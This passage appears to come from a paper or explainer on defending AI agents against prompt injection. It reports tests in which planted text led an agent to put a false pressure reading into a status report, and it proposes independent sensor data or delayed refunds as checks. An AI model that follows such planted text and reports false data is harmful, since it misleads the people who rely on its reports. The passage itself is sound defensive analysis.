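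When Aljumaily and colleagues tested the strictest enforcement point on real models, every successful attack involved the same task. The agent had to write a status report, and planted text made it report a false pressure reading. More detailed rules would not help with this task, because checking the call could not reveal that the reading was false. An independent reading from the pressure sensor could reveal the error.

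If no such record is available at the time of the call, delaying the action can help. The shop can hold refunds for a day, compare them with the courier's latest records, and cancel some false ones before paying them, though honest customers will also wait a day longer.
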